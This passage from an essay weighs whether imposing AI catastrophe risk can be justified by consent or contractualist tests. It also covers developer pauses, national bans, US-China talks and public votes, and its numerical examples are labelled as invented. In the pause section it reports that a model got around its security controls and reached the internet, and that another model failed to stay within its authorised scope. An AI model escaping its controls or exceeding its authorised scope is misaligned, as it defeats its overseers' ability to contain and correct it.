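AI development does poorly on several of van de Poel's conditions. For example, no legislature seems to have voted to approve an attempt to build superintelligence. His framework also has a problem with collective risks, such as a reactor meltdown, which are part of the reason he gave up individual consent. He keeps the right to withdraw partly to prevent a "tyranny of the majority", in which a democratic body sacrifices some people for the common good. But nobody can withdraw from a collective risk without ending it for everyone, so the right either protects nobody or becomes the veto he wanted to avoid. A minority exposed to such a risk has to rely on his other conditions.

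Gradual introduction has a similar limit. It works when early mistakes are small enough to learn from, as the year's incidents with runaway agents were, but a developer cannot learn from a mistake that kills everyone. Van de Poel also warns against letting thrilling but unlikely scenarios crowd out ordinary ethical problems, such as "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying robots might consume the planet. Someone who puts AI extinction in the same class as grey goo will think the rest of his framework is enough.

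### Could anyone reasonably refuse?

When actual agreement is impossible to get, some philosophers ask what people could reasonably refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* describes T. M. Scanlon's theory, in which an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. An act can pass this test without people's permission, and Simmons would call passing it implied consent at most. But the test offers a way to distinguish driving past a pedestrian from playing Russian roulette with her life.

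James Lenman's *Contractualism and risk imposition* (2008) considers an Aim Consistency Principle, which gives weight to the aims an action is consistent with, whatever the person actually intends. A careful driver's conduct is consistent with the aim that nobody gets hurt, even though she knows that drivers kill people every day, while a drunk driver's conduct is not. The principle may be too easy to satisfy. A developer running a 10% risk of catastrophe would be delighted if nothing went wrong, so its conduct is in some sense consistent with wanting everyone to survive. On a stricter reading, the developer meets the principle only if someone who truly aimed at everyone's survival would run that risk, and people who disagree about AI would disagree about that too.

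Johann Frick compares people's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. On his view, ex ante contractualism, each person has a claim for or against a policy that depends on its expected value to her, and the right policy satisfies the strongest single claim. Take the woman of 60 with incurable cancer and the healthy child, who stand to gain and lose differently from fast AI development. She gains about two years from the chance of a cure. He gains perhaps three months, but loses 75 years if a catastrophe comes soon. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, their claims are equal when

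75*p* − 0.25 = 2 − 2*p*

which gives a *p* of about 2.9%. Above that, the child's claim against fast development is the stronger, and below it the woman's claim in favour wins. So Frick's view gives a definite answer, but it turns on a probability that experts cannot agree on.

The main objection is that a plan can look fair in prospect and still have an appalling outcome. Suppose scientists choose one of 10,000 people by lot for an experiment that will kill him and save 100 of the others. Before the draw, each person has a one-in-10,000 chance of being killed and about a one-in-100 chance of being saved. Everybody gains in expectation, so judged by prospects nobody has a claim against the plan, yet few people would help force the chosen man into the laboratory. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the ex ante view has implications contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that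 these should push them to an ex post approach, which judges a policy by what actually happens to people. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that views like Frick's cannot explain why the eventual victims of a useful but risky practice deserve compensation.

The ex post approach, by contrast, is too strict. If a piece of an aeroplane kills a man in his garden, his complaint outweighs any passenger's convenience, so judging only by outcomes would seem to rule out all flights. It would also forbid AI development at almost any level of risk. Some contractualists therefore weigh both the harm and how likely it was.

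Hansson thinks that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if the risk belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. This fits ordinary traffic well, since she accepts the risk from her neighbours' cars because they accept the risk from hers, and she gets ambulances and groceries from the same system. However, a system can benefit someone overall while containing one risk that is far out of proportion to the rest, and it is unclear what the Malawian farmer receives in return for the risk that a Californian company imposes on him.

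All these tests need a threshold, and people differ in how much risk they will tolerate. *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) objects that some people could therefore reasonably reject any threshold the theory sets, and proposes adjusting the threshold to a population's average attitude to risk. That would improve on a threshold chosen by developers, but anyone more cautious than average would still face more risk than they would accept. Someone would also have to measure the average and enforce the threshold.

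### Five developers

Suppose five companies are trying to build superintelligence, three in the United States and two in China. Each has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If *n* companies carry on, the total risk is

1 − 0.99^*n*

which is 4.9% for all five. All the numbers are invented.

| What happens | Who decides | Risk that remains | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One resident objects | The resident | 4.9% | None |
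| One company stops | That company | 3.9% | 20% |
| The United States bans the work | Congress and the president | 2.0% | 59% |
| Both countries ban it, but one company continues in secret | Two governments, and one cheat | 1.0% | 80% |
| Both countries ban it and everyone complies | Two governments | 0% | 100% |

Small changes to the assumptions can remove most of the benefit of one company stopping. If its engineers and customers move to the other four, and the extra haste raises each rival's risk from 1% to 1.25%, the total risk is back at 4.9%. If all five companies use the same methods and would fail for the same reason, the total risk is 1% whether or not one of them stops.

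The company most willing to stop may be the one whose stopping reduces the risk least. Suppose a cautious company carries a 0.2% risk and the other four carry 1.2% each, which again makes a total of about 4.9%. If the cautious company stops, the total risk only falls to 4.7%. This is the best argument for careful developers to keep developing AI, though any developer can believe it is the careful one.

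A company can reduce the risk without stopping permanently. If it uses a pause to halve its own 1% risk, the total falls to 4.4%. But a pause after which the company carries on exactly as before only delays the risk.

### A developer's pause

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, after a model got around its security controls and reached the internet. Soon afterwards, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The halt did not last, as by 19 November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was listing GPT-6.2 Astra among the new models in *AI #195*.

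Anthropic's commitments have changed more than once. In February 2026, as Semafor reported, it dropped a pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer do so without a significant lead over a competitor. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay that did not depend on rivals. Anthropic would put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

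WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the American companies are usually within a few months of one another and Chinese developers seldom trail them by more than a year. The same report gives him some support, citing an estimate by researchers at METR, a non-profit organisation that had access to Anthropic's internal data, that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a 12-week delay would have then. However, smaller internal research continues during the delay, while dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

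Outsiders have no good way to check any of this. A critical software blogger points out in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training start. The company also exempts safety research from its 14-day wait and decides for itself what counts as safety research. The blogger still accepts that the delay is real, because Anthropic had already disclosed it to investors in October, in a filing where a false statement carries legal risk. That filing described a delay of "more than a month" and presented it as a business risk.

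A developer's pause is the easiest collective decision to trigger, since a few executives can order it in an afternoon and end it just as quickly. It binds no one else, and the public has no say in when it starts or what would justify ending it. In van de Poel's terms, a pause shows that developers can stop, but not that the people exposed to the risk can make them stop.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes development can be done safely. He relies on a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices attract talented staff and so push rivals to copy them. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company racing to superintelligence so that it can lead on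 safety also induces others to race. In the five-company example, the dispute is about whether a careful company lowers its rivals' 1% risk more than its presence raises it.

### A national ban or licence

A law binds companies whether or not they choose to be cautious. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Two months later, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for an urgent pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

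A licence would be less drastic and closer to what happens in medicine, where an ethics committee can refuse a trial until the investigators have made it safe enough. Amodei's November proposals for Congress amount to something like a licence. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing by the government or licensed auditors, and give evaluators access similar to an employee's. A regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Two further principles would limit how fast developers may use AI systems to build their successors, and block training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. The Tech Trenches blogger reports that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one.

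On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed a similar scheme in *People must remain in control of the future*. It would limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability and raise the limits as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. A company could pass each threshold only after showing that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's leaders would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would ask at the first threshold whether people can still monitor the model. They also say that they paused in September at a significant competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A shared rule would remove that uncertainty, which may be why companies that otherwise resent regulation want this rule.

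So far the American government has preferred voluntary commitments. President Trump and six technology companies signed one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" or anything that would stifle the technology, though he has also said that the technology needs watching. A ban would need his signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress to override his veto.

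If Congress passed a ban, it could remove 59% of the risk in the example. It could remove more if most of the danger lies with the American companies, or less if researchers moved abroad. Congress would also be deciding for the roughly 96% of the world's population who are not American and could not vote out its members. It also decides for them when it does nothing, as it did through the incidents of 2026, but fewer people notice it then.

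### An agreement between governments

Only an agreement that covers all the leading developers could remove nearly all the risk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which would meet by November. Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models before release and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents.

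A warning channel is useful, much as prompt notice would have been useful to Australia's Medicare, but it does not oblige either country to stop anything. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement. Bessent also said it would not affect the two countries' competition for supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Two days before the presidents' summit opened, his government had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

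Both governments have a reason to hesitate. In the five-company example, if America stops and China does not, a 2.0% risk remains and China alone would hold a very powerful technology. Each side might prefer that both stop rather than neither, but still carry on for fear that the other will cheat. Inspection would ease that fear. Large training runs need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so they are easier to detect than a laboratory growing a virus, though better algorithms could make them smaller and easier to hide.

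Some other countries want more, and in September world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls for pacing, coordination and help for countries with less capacity, but also wanted practical solutions. Even a binding treaty between Washington and Beijing would represent only about a fifth of humanity, and officials in Beijing do not answer to voters. A treaty could therefore end a Malawian farmer's exposure to AI risk without anyone having asked him. He might not mind, but the same two governments could just as easily agree on a level of risk that suits them.

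### Asking the public

Aguirre works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI and organised the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The second condition makes the public's agreement necessary even if scientists are satisfied.

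The statement does not define "strong". American regulators left the same gap in their rules for emergency trials. The institute's own survey of 2,000 American adults, published the same month, found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The survey is not binding, and the institute has an interest in its results. Few respondents can have thought about the question for long, and surveys about hypothetical trials gave very different results depending on how investigators described the trials.

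A referendum could bind a government, and a citizens' assembly might help voters prepare for one. In an assembly, perhaps 100 randomly chosen residents question experts over several weekends and then make recommendations. Ireland held one before its voters changed the constitution's rules on abortion in 2018. Random selection reflects a clear majority quite reliably. If 64% of a population wanted to wait, there would be less than a 1% chance that 50 or fewer of 100 randomly chosen members agreed. The process is meant to inform members, and their views may change as they learn more. After a day of presentations about drug trials, most of the patients in a study by Kass and Faden's team still wanted a choice of their own.

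An assembly cannot give each person a separate choice. If 36% of voters oppose waiting, they must wait too, and if a majority votes to go ahead, the minority bears the risk. Children and people not yet born have no vote, although they have the most years to lose. Safeguards can reduce the unfairness. A rule might require two-thirds support for going ahead, count separately the approval of groups with more at stake, or require the government to ask voters again before each capability threshold. Van de Poel's condition that people can influence when an experiment stops supports asking again, which would give voters repeated chances to refuse, as deferred consent does for a patient who is still being treated.

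A higher threshold also lets a minority deny everyone else the benefits. If going ahead requires two-thirds approval, 34% can block it. This may be right when the risk is extinction and the benefits can wait, but it gives opponents' preferences more weight than supporters'.

### Lives lost by waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that waiting also harms people. He considers only the interests of people alive now. Everyone alive will die of something, and superintelligence might cure ageing and disease, so he compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette. On that view, people alive today should often accept quite a high chance of catastrophe. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

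The harm from a pause depends on how many deaths AI would prevent. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly seven million every six weeks. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of deaths, and an industry-wide pause delayed this by its own length, a six-week pause would result in about 700,000 deaths that AI would otherwise have prevented.

| Length of pause | Lives lost by waiting, if AI prevents a tenth of deaths | Cut in the chance of extinction needed to save as many |
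|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.7 million | 0.009 percentage points |
| One year | 6 million | 0.075 percentage points |
| Ten years | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |

A six-week pause looks well worthwhile. In the five-company example, one company that halved its risk cut the total by almost half a percentage point, more than 50 times the reduction needed in the first row. A ten-year ban could be worthwhile too if researchers used it to make the technology much safer, but a ban of any length would fail if it only postponed the danger. If AI would prevent nine deaths in ten, as an optimist about ageing might hope, a ten-year delay would lead to 540 million deaths that AI would have prevented. To justify that, the ban would have to cut the risk by 6.75 percentage points, more than the total risk of 4.9%.

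The comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's consent. A man with a failing heart may accept a one-in-ten chance of dying in surgery, but his consent doesn't allow the surgeon to operate on anyone else. Some of the people Bostrom wants to save would refuse the risk from AI, and others would plead to take it. If they voted, the losing group would have to live with the other's decision. A country that chose to wait could reconsider every year, whereas extinction can't be reversed, but a woman with two years to live might die before the second vote.
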